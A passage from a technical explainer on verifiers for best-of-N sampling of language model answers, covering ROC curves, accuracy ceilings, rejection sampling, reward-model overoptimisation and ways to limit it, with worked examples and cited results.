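| Total | 92 | 200 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepts, here 81 out of 92, or 88%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of failed attempts that it accepts, here 43 out of 200, or 21.5%. *Precision* is the share of accepted attempts that are successful, here 81 out of 124, or 65%. Kev-4B judged 82% of the attempts correctly, but rejecting every attempt would have been correct 68% of the time, because most attempts failed. The larger language models in the same test were stricter. They accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful attempts, but 77% to 89% of the attempts they accepted were successful.

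A higher threshold lowers both rates, because the verifier accepts fewer wrong answers and also fewer right ones. The *ROC curve* plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve summarises it in one number. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) interprets this area as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for a score unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect ranking.

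In the 8 + 4 × 5 example, the flawed verifier scored the right answer higher in four of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so its area under the ROC curve is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.92, it accepts only the overrated wrong answer C, which gives a true-positive rate of zero and a false-positive rate of a third. At 0.80, it also accepts both right answers, so the true-positive rate rises to 100% and the false-positive rate stays at a third.

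### Results on hard proofs and agents' work

Older tests of verifiers used fairly easy problems with short answers. *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit and colleagues, uses 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, most requiring a full proof, and 200 solutions from three leading models of 2025. Specialists spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages a verifier's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%.

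GPT-5 reached 89.7% at deciding whether a whole solution was correct, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 57.0%. Verifiers trained to score steps did badly. The best known, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark but 37.3 on this one. Weak verifiers mostly failed by accepting almost every step, so they had high true-positive rates but caught few errors.

Verifiers checked solutions more accurately when they reasoned for longer. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 on individual steps at low reasoning effort and 74.6 at high effort, on a scale where a high score requires accuracy on both correct and incorrect steps. Taking a vote over repeated quick checks barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

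For an agent, the verifier has to read a long record of actions. Kwok and colleagues drew five attempts per task from GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Their prompted verifier raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%; a perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues, they chose among three attempts, each from a different model. The success rate was 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best single model and 84.4% for a perfect choice. Both gains were less than half of what perfect selection would have achieved.

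A verifier trained on agents' failures can outperform a much larger general model. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters. When choosing among the same attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Scout reached 90.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3%. Scout's lead was smaller on SWE-bench Verified (78.0% to 75.8%), probably because most of its training examples came from command-line tasks.

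### Why a headline accuracy can mislead

A verifier can have a high area under the ROC curve because it separates easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and the verifier gives all ten a score of 1. Only one answer to the second is right, and the verifier gives all ten a score of 0. The area under the curve is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, so best-of-N with this verifier would be no better than picking an answer at random.

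*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general relation:

pooled area = λ × (area within questions) + (1 − λ) × (area between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. It is 18 out of 100 in the example, but it is usually tiny in a test with hundreds of questions. The pooled figure then barely measures how well the verifier ranks answers to the same question, which is the ranking best-of-N needs.

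Pooling answers to different questions can make a verifier seem better at picking right answers than it is, though the size of this effect varies. Zhou and colleagues studied scores based on how confidently a model chose its tokens, not trained verifiers. For all five models tested, these scores separated easy questions from hard ones better than they separated right answers from wrong ones to the same question. For one model, they were close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Iyengar found a much smaller difference for a verifier of software fixes, with an area under the curve of 0.79 when tasks were pooled and 0.75 within a task. Comparing only answers to the same question avoids the problem. Kwok and colleagues did this, and their verifier ranked the successful attempt higher in about 78% of pairs.

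Even when the area under the ROC curve is correctly computed within each question, it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, whereas best-of-N uses only the top-scoring answer. Suppose a verifier ranks 99% of wrong answers below every right one and the other 1% above every right one, which gives an area of 0.99. If half of all samples are wrong, the chance that best-of-N selects one of the overrated answers is 2% with four samples and 39% with 100. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is closer to real use than the original RewardBench because a reward model has to pick from more than two answers.

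Which verifier looks best also depends on the wrong answers in the test. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) tested verifiers on wrong statements that denied an event shown in a video, and on others that closely matched the content of the right statement. The verifier that had done best on the denials scored 81.9% on them, while the one that had done best on the closely matched statements scored only 55.8% on the denials. A published ranking may therefore not hold for the mistakes that a particular generator makes.

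Most tests mark only the final answer, so a verifier gets credit for choosing a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking of final answers with manual marking of whole solutions. Accuracy was lower under manual marking at every N, and drawing more samples didn't close the gap. For one model tested on several datasets, flawed solutions with right answers were more common on the harder datasets.

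Faulty reasoning behind a right answer matters little to someone who needs only a number, but a great deal to someone who needs a proof. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Faulty reasoning also affects training, because an outcome verifier learns from labels based only on the final answer. Lightman and colleagues replaced those labels with whole-solution verdicts from their large step verifier, which could reject a right answer with faulty reasoning, and the resulting outcome verifier was noticeably better.

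## How do a verifier's errors limit the gain from more samples?

As N grows, accuracy on any question the model can solve climbs towards 100% if the verifier is perfect, but usually levels off at a lower *accuracy ceiling* if the verifier makes mistakes. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly where this ceiling lies. For a single question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on pass@1 and the verifier's ROC curve on that question. A trained reward model and a prompted language model with the same ROC curve on a question therefore give the same accuracy at every N.

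### The formula

Let p be the chance that one sample is right, and let T(F) be the true-positive rate at the point on the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is F. Then

accuracy(N) = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The formula adds up all the ways a wrong answer can win. Suppose a wrong answer in the batch would be outscored by a share F of the wrong answers the model could give. The ROC curve gives the share T(F) of right answers that would also outscore it. So ψ(F) is the chance that another sample scores lower than this wrong answer, and ψ(F)^(N−1) is the chance that all the other N − 1 samples do. The integral averages this over F from 0 to 1, because a randomly drawn wrong answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of wrong answers. A batch contains N(1 − p) wrong answers on average and only one answer can win, so multiplying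 by N(1 − p) gives the total chance of a wrong result. With a perfect verifier, T(F) is always 1 and the formula reduces to pass@N.

At N = 2, the integral depends only on the area under the curve, A:

gain from one sample to two = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

The verifier matters only when one sample is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). It then picks the right one with probability A, compared with 1/2 for a random choice.

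For large N, only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes. If s is the slope of the curve at the origin, then

ceiling = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

A slope of 9 means that a right answer is nine times as likely as a wrong one to score at the top of the range. The formula is easier to use with odds, because the odds of success at the ceiling are the slope, s, times the odds for a single sample. If some share of right answers, however small, scores higher than every wrong answer, accuracy instead approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

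### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a yes/no verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Best-of-N picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all answers if the verifier accepts none. Dorner and colleagues show that random tie-breaking corresponds to joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines. Here the lines run from the origin to (10%, 90%) and then to (100%, 100%). The area under them is 0.90, so a second sample raises accuracy by 0.3 × 0.7 × (2 × 0.90 − 1), or 16.8 percentage points.

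The rest of the example needs no integral. The verifier accepts 27% of all samples rightly and 7% wrongly, so it accepts 34% in total, and 27/34 of those, or 79.4%, are right. With probability 0.66^N it accepts nothing, and a random pick from the rejected answers is right only 4.5% of the time. Therefore

accuracy(N) = 0.794 × (1 − 0.66^N) + 0.045 × 0.66^N

| Samples | This verifier | Perfect verifier |
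|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 46.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 76.7% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 79.3% | 99.7% |
| No limit | 79.4% | 100% |

The first three extra samples add 35 points. Going from 8 samples to 16 adds 2.6 points, and all samples beyond 16 together add about 0.1. Calculating with odds gives the same ceiling of 79.4%. A single sample has odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying these by the slope, 0.9/0.1 = 9, gives odds of 27 to 7.

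The same verifier does much worse on a harder question. If pass@1 is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 19, which caps accuracy at 32%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% raises the multiplier to 90 and the cap to 83%. To reach 95%, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers could accept only one in 400 wrong answers. Extra samples could help most on hard questions, but those questions also require the most accurate verifier.

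### Ceilings in practice

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives, wrong answers that the verifier accepts, limit the gain from resampling regardless of the number of samples. They used the ordinary unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier, and much larger sets of hidden tests to check whether programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. As a result, several weaker models with unlimited samples would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt.

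Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass the ordinary tests on one of these benchmarks. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. The tests catch a smaller share of a strong model's mistakes, but the strong model makes far fewer of them. Suppose the weak model has a pass@1 of 10% on a problem, the strong one has 90%, and every right program passes. With Iyengar's two false-positive rates, the ceilings are 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

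Language models used as judges can be much more lenient than the verifier in the worked example. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At those rates, a question with a pass@1 of 30% would have a ceiling of 44%. Taking the majority verdict of nine such calls raised the two rates to 95.5% and 53.4%, which slightly lowered the ratio of the first to the second. Repeated checks raise the ceiling only if they increase that ratio. They did so on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where nine calls raised the average ceiling from 56.9% to 63.8%.

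When a verifier gives finer scores than a yes/no judge, the accuracy of best-of-N depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are right, rather than on the average quality of all answers above a threshold. This can make the ceiling on accuracy higher or lower than a yes/no judge's. Iyengar also chose answers by the combined score from Weaver, the ensemble of weak verifiers described above. With 4 to 64 samples, this gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per answer.

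A benchmark's average ceiling depends on how the verifier's false positives are distributed across questions, as well as on their average rate. Suppose every question has a pass@1 of 30% and the verifier always accepts 90% of right answers. If it accepts 10% of the wrong answers to each question, the ceiling is 79.4% on every question. If it instead accepts every wrong answer on a tenth of the questions and none on the others, its average false-positive rate is still 10%, but the average ceiling is 93%. Real tests can be closer to the second pattern. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but had high false-positive rates for a minority. Better tests for those few problems would raise the average ceiling more than a small improvement everywhere.

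### Rejection sampling

Best-of-N always draws N answers, even if the first is excellent. *Rejection sampling* draws one answer at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. Its accuracy is the verifier's precision at that threshold:

accuracy = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

average number of draws = 1 / (pT + (1 − p)F)

In the worked example, rejection sampling reaches 79.4% accuracy with an average of 2.9 draws. Best-of-3 reaches 57.9%, and best-of-N needs 16 samples to get within 0.1 percentage points of 79.4%. Rejection sampling does better because it stops early when it finds an acceptable answer and keeps drawing when it doesn't.

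Dorner and colleagues proved that rejection sampling with an average of N draws is at least as accurate as best-of-N whenever the ROC curve is concave. Concave means that the curve's slope never increases as the threshold becomes more lenient, so a higher score is never weaker evidence that an answer is right. The advantage of rejection sampling disappears as compute grows, because both methods approach the same ceiling. Concavity also guarantees that best-of-N never becomes less accurate with more samples; without it, accuracy can fall at large N.

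Rejection sampling has practical disadvantages. Best-of-N can generate all its answers at once, so a user waits about as long as the slowest one takes. Rejection sampling has to check each answer before deciding whether to draw another. In the example, 29% of runs need more than three draws and 1.6% need more than ten. If no answer passes, the program never stops unless someone caps the number of draws. A program could draw small batches and check the answers after each batch, which would shorten the wait but waste some samples.

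Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because using one threshold for many questions requires scores that are comparable across questions, which preference reward models don't guarantee. A yes/no verifier avoids this problem. In Iyengar's simulations with public tests on CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate as taking a fixed number of samples and used 5% to 25% less compute. The reduction was modest because most problems were too hard for any of the models, so there was often no accepted program to stop at.

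The same ceiling may also affect training. Dorner and colleagues considered reinforcement learning that rewards a model when the verifier accepts its answer and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible policy produces the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling. Such a model would give its improved answers in one attempt, but the verifier's precision would still limit their accuracy.

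### Why small-N results do not reveal large-N results

The gain from the second sample depends on the area under the whole ROC curve, while the ceiling depends on the slope at one end. Verifiers with the same area can therefore give the same gain from the second sample but have very different ceilings. The table shows three yes/no verifiers, each with an area of 0.90, on a question with a pass@1 of 30%.

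| Samples | Accepts 80% of right, 0% of wrong | Accepts 90% of right, 10% of wrong | Accepts 100% of right, 20% of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| 8 | 89.7% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 98.9% | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 79.4% | 68.2% |

The verifier that rejects a fifth of right answers ends up best. Rejecting a right answer only slows progress, because the program will find another if it keeps sampling, but more sampling doesn't undo the harm of accepting a wrong answer.

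Rare false positives are hard to notice with few samples. Iyengar proved that when the answer is chosen at random from those the verifier accepts, false positives lower accuracy by at most N times the average false-positive rate, compared with a verifier that misses the same right answers but accepts no wrong ones. With four samples and a rate of 0.5%, the loss is at most two percentage points. The difference can be much larger with more samples. On the question with a pass@1 of 5%, lowering the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% raises accuracy from 14.9% to 17.0% with four samples, and from 32.1% to 80.3% with 64.

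Dorner and colleagues proved that best-of-N accuracies observed up to some number of samples cannot determine accuracy at larger N. For any such accuracies from a verifier whose ceiling is below 100%, there are other verifiers that match them as closely as one likes, but whose accuracy eventually goes to zero or to 100%. The proof changes only the ranking of a tiny share of top-scoring answers. If 0.1% of wrong answers moved above every right one, accuracy at N = 16 in the worked example would change by at most 1.1 points. At N = 1,000, about half of all batches would contain one of those wrong answers and return it. Assuming that the accuracy curve is concave rules out such a fall, but not a later rise to 100%.

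Measuring accuracy directly at large N avoids extrapolation but requires many generated answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, asked how many are needed to guarantee a best-of-N curve to within a margin ε for every N up to a maximum K. They proved that any valid method needs at least on the order of K/ε answers, because it has to rule out a rare top-scoring answer that would change the result at K. In one study with 100 questions, K = 64 and a margin of about three points, their method needed 79,133 answers, while a standard statistical design would have needed 192,000. An unbiased curve without any guarantee takes only 6,400.

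Many real curves flatten early. Sarkar and Baichoo found that, across 185 other sets of scored answers, the median curve came within about three points of its best value by ten samples. This is a reasonable guide to what usually happens, but a new verifier may behave differently.

### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with small Qwen and Llama models as generators and models from the same two families as verifiers. Each verifier reasoned about an answer before scoring it from 0 to 10. In some tests, they averaged five such scores to reduce ties. For each of a few GSM8K questions, they drew and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curves, and compared the formula's predictions with simulated best-of-N and rejection sampling.

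The predictions closely matched the simulations. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for different verifiers up to three samples and then diverged, as predicted from the slopes of their ROC curves near the origin. On another question, rejection sampling beat best-of-N even though one verifier's curve was not fully concave, so the advantage can hold when the theory's concavity condition is not fully met. The ROC curves and the simulations were based on the same 1,000 answers. The close match therefore confirms that the formula works with real, uneven scores, but it doesn't show how well a curve estimated from a small sample would predict new results.

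The theory covers one question at a time, so the researchers also ran best-of-N and rejection sampling on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B verified them. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 attempts, and a question counted as wrong if no answer had passed. With the same small average number of samples, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N on both test sets, but the gap closed as the number grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy at low compute and noticeably different accuracy at higher compute, so a test with only a few samples would not have shown the difference between them.

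### Predicting the gain from labelled answers

One can still predict the gain at a chosen N, given more information than a few early points on the curve. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, tried to predict which models gain most from best-of-64. They tested 56 combinations of a trained model and a task (40 in mathematics and 16 in programming), using models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 labelled questions at three temperatures.

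Their predictor is a linear regression on temperature and four statistics of these answers: how much the share of the most common answer varies between questions, how spread out the answers to a typical question are, how much their lengths vary, and how early the first right answer appears. Zhang and Li fitted it to combinations whose gains they had already measured with a reward model, then tested it on models and tasks left out of the fit. The rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Pass@1 alone predicted the gains poorly (−0.24), but the average spread of answers did almost as well as the full predictor on a matched set of 50 combinations (0.889 against 0.890).

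This is compatible with the impossibility result of Dorner and colleagues, who showed that early accuracies alone do not determine later ones if the verifier could be anything. Zhang and Li had 64 answers per question and measured the gains of similar models at N = 64, so they were comparing models at a known N rather than extrapolating to a larger one. They also used the same reward model throughout their main test, so the regression could fit how its scores typically behave. When they measured the gains with a second reward model, the correlation was still 0.85, perhaps because the two reward models rank these kinds of answers similarly.

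The predictor works less well on data unlike its training data. A version with 18 statistics, fitted without any programming tasks, ranked the programming gains in roughly the wrong order (−0.56). One likely reason is that the researchers counted two programs as the same answer if their function names and argument lists matched, even if the code behaved differently. The 18-statistic version's predictions also had zero correlation with the gains from majority voting. The method is useful for choosing which of many similar models to test fully. It predicts the order of the gains better than chance, but not well enough to predict how accurate any one model will be.

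Measuring the verifier's errors gives a more direct forecast. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) predicted the quality of personalised text for N up to 30 from four statistics of a reward model's behaviour. The average relative error was 2.9% across 15 combinations of task and reward model. The method scaled each prediction using the curve that a perfect selector would produce, so it too relied on information about large N.

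Iyengar used a small set of labelled answers and the verifier's decisions on them to estimate how difficulty and error rates varied across questions, then forecast accuracy for up to 8,192 samples, well beyond the number measured. With a simulated yes/no verifier, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early results, because the power law kept rising past the ceiling. With real tests on CodeContests, the error was 2.1 points for Iyengar's method and 2.8 for the power law.

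The power law did better for choosing the top-scoring answer, with an average error of 1.6 points against 3.3 on software tasks with up to 16 samples. A yes/no verifier accepts many answers, so a modest labelled sample can show how often it is wrong. Top-score selection depends on the few highest scores, and a small sample contains hardly any of those. Replacing the observed extremes of the score distribution with a bell curve turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate. Even a yes/no verifier needs a fair amount of labelling if its errors are rare. To be 95% confident that the verifier's false-positive rate on a question is below 1%, a tester would have to check about 300 wrong answers and find that it accepted none.

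## When do more samples make the answer worse, and what prevents it?

With some verifiers, best-of-N returns worse answers as N grows, even though the verifier's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. It happens because a larger batch is more likely to include one of the rare answers that the verifier badly overrates, and best-of-N then returns that answer.

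### Measuring the decline

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond 400 samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and used each one to choose the best of N answers from a GPT-3 model. As N grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising.

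The gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants for a given reward model, and d measures how far best-of-N has moved from the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probabilities for each answer: the chance that best-of-N returns it and the chance that the original model writes it. The divergence is the average logarithm of their ratio, over the answers that best-of-N returns. An answer that outscores a share u of the model's answers becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely under best-of-N, and averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

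KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula is accurate when every individual answer is very unlikely, as with long texts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model gives two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000.

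The distance d grows very slowly with N, from 1.9 at N = 100 to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their curve after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and then declines gently. If the peak is at N = 100, 92% of the maximum gain remains at N = 1,000, and it takes about 5 million samples to lose all of it. Some later experiments found much steeper declines.

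Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of its training examples, and choosing the highest score from many samples then favours answers that are far too long. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, luck accounts for part of the winner's score, but its true quality still rises with N.

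The gold model was also a reward model, so it probably shared some errors with the smaller ones, and human judges might have seen a different decline. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design with newer models, pairing a gold model of 70 billion parameters with smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and, for each one, found the N up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold score.

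The gain at this peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data added slightly less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well. The pattern held, a little less tightly, when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. In a simplified model, they also proved that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

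where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence and q is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, extra samples can't raise this limit. Since K is roughly log N, the useful N grows at most about in proportion to the amount of relevant preference data.

### A contest between the highest scores

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain how a verifier can be good on average and still fail at large N. If each sample is right with probability p, N samples contain about pN right answers and (1 − p)N wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With two samples, this depends on how the scores of typical right and wrong answers compare, but with thousands it depends on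 the upper tails of the two score distributions, meaning how often each kind of answer gets an exceptionally high score.

There are four main patterns. The conditions in the last column apply when the scores for right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw, respectively.

| In a random pair, the higher score usually goes to | At the very top, scores come mostly from | Accuracy as N grows | Normal distributions |
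|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Right answers | Rises towards 100% | μc > μw, σc > σw |
| The wrong answer | Right answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% | μc < μw, σc > σw |
| The right answer | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% | μc > μw, σc < σw |
| The wrong answer | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% | μc < μw, σc < σw |

The third pattern is the most misleading, because a test with few samples shows only the improvement. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this equal for right and wrong answers gives the approximate turning point:

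n* = exp((μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²)

With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is larger by 0.5, about 259 if it is larger by 0.3, and about 5 × 10²¹ if it is larger by only 0.1, in which case nobody would ever see the decline. The formula estimates where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one, which is close to but not exactly the best N. It also ignores p.

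Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, their scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Then n* is about 7, and numerical integration gives these accuracies:

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 61% | 65% | 64% | 61% | 50% | 21% |

This agrees with the result of Dorner and colleagues that accuracy on a question can fall only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave. The slope of the curve at any threshold is the density of right answers at that score divided by the density of wrong ones. In the example, the slope is 2.2 at a score of 2, 0.6 at a score of 4 and 0.1 at a score of 5, so an answer that scores 2 is right 69% of the time and one that scores 5 only 12% of the time. The curve isn't concave because it starts almost flat at the strictest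 thresholds and then steepens. Its slope at the origin is zero, so the accuracy ceiling is also zero. If the standard deviations are equal and right answers have a higher mean, the density ratio rises with the score, so the curve is concave and accuracy never falls.

Yano and colleagues measured how common this is by using six reward models to score answers that Brown and colleagues had saved. The data covered 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, with 10,000 answers for each. Right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher mean but wrong answers had the wider spread, the pattern that eventually leads to a decline.

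The turning point may often come at too large a number of samples to matter. Putting the published averages for one generator on GSM8K into the formula gives an n* of about 20 for the reward model RAMO and more than a trillion for one of the Skywork models. These figures are rough because the formula applies to single questions and real scores are often skewed. But they show that the formula can predict overoptimisation for two reward models when only one would cause trouble in practice.

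### Programs that pass weak tests

A yes/no verifier that does better than chance has a concave ROC curve, so extra samples can't lower its accuracy on any one question. They can still do more harm than good if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied this with short programming problems. They drew programs one at a time until one passed the ordinary tests or the attempts ran out. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and no program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even ignoring the computation used. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

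On any one problem, a program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. But easy problems soon get a correct program that passes, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. The size of this effect varied, and for the Code Llama models the share of wrong programs rose slowly enough that a higher limit on attempts was often best.

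The wrong programs that passed the tests were often plausible. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the tests used only whole numbers. The wrong programs that passed also followed requested naming and layout rules less often than correct programs did.

In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, and found that the more attempts a problem had needed before an answer passed, the more often that answer was wrong. Language models used as judges underestimated how often the accepted answers were wrong.

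Better tests are the obvious remedy. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a verifier that searches for inputs likely to separate right programs from wrong ones. One such input exposed a wrong program that had passed all of a benchmark's tests. But *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by a model often miss the kinds of bugs that people write.

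More tests don't help much if they all rest on the same mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks with a false premise, using tests written by the verifier. It measured how often a wrong program was selected from 64 candidates when a correct one was available. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 left this rate unchanged on one benchmark and lowered it by only 2.6 points on another. The extra tests didn't cover the cases that would have contradicted the premise.

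### Stopping early

If accuracy rises and then falls, the program can stop sampling near the peak, but it has to find the peak without knowing which answers are right. Yano and colleagues estimate the peak by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to a question's scores and assuming that the group with the higher mean contains the right answers. After at least 32 samples, the program stops if the group with the lower mean has the wider spread and the number of samples has passed the estimated peak, n*. It then returns the highest-scoring answer so far.

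The table shows the percentage of right answers for two reward models, over all questions and over those where overoptimisation occurred.

| Reward model and questions | 32 samples | 8,192 samples | Limit of 8,192, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B, all | 32.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Skywork 1.7B, overoptimised only | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Allen AI 8B, all | 31.5 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| Allen AI 8B, overoptimised only | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

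The rule's most reliable benefit was using fewer samples, 28% fewer with the first reward model and 32% fewer with the second. On the overoptimised questions, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy and did worse than a fixed limit of 32 samples. But that limit would have been worse overall, because accuracy on the other questions kept rising with more samples.

The minimum of 32 samples also means that the rule can't help much if the true turning point is at 7. The two fitted groups may not correspond to right and wrong answers, because the fit finds two groups even if every sample is wrong. In 11% of the cases that Yano and colleagues checked, wrong answers had the higher mean score, so the labels were reversed. This usually does no harm because the stopping condition isn't met, but in 1.4% of cases the rule could stop just before accuracy began to recover. Requiring a gap of at least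 1 between the means cut this to 0.4%, but also reduced the share of cases in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

### Choosing less sharply

Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. A softer rule draws one of the N answers at random and favours those with higher scores:

chance of returning answer i = exp(θrᵢ) / Σ exp(θrⱼ)

At θ = 0, every answer has the same chance of being chosen, and as θ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. With scores of 1, 2 and 4, the top answer is chosen 84% of the time at θ = 1 and 63% of the time at θ = 0.5. Cobbe and colleagues take a vote among the top-ranked solutions, which also relies less on a single score.

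Softer selection allows a large batch to be drawn without selecting as hard as the batch size allows, but Aouad and colleagues found that the reward model's training data still limits the result. When they tried many values of θ on batches of 8,192 answers, the highest gold score again grew roughly as √(log M). The user still pays for every sample and has to choose θ, which, like N, can be too high.

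The rule also gives little protection against large errors. At θ = 1, an answer that the reward model overrates by 10 points is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as an equally good answer with an accurate score. Softening works best when the top scores are close together and their order is mostly noise.

### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much an imperfect reward model can cost. Let ε² be the model's average squared error on the generator's own answers. Let C measure how unusual the desired answers are for the generator. If the aim is always to return a particular answer that the generator writes once in 100 attempts, C is 100. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any selection method, there are cases where the loss in true quality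 is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

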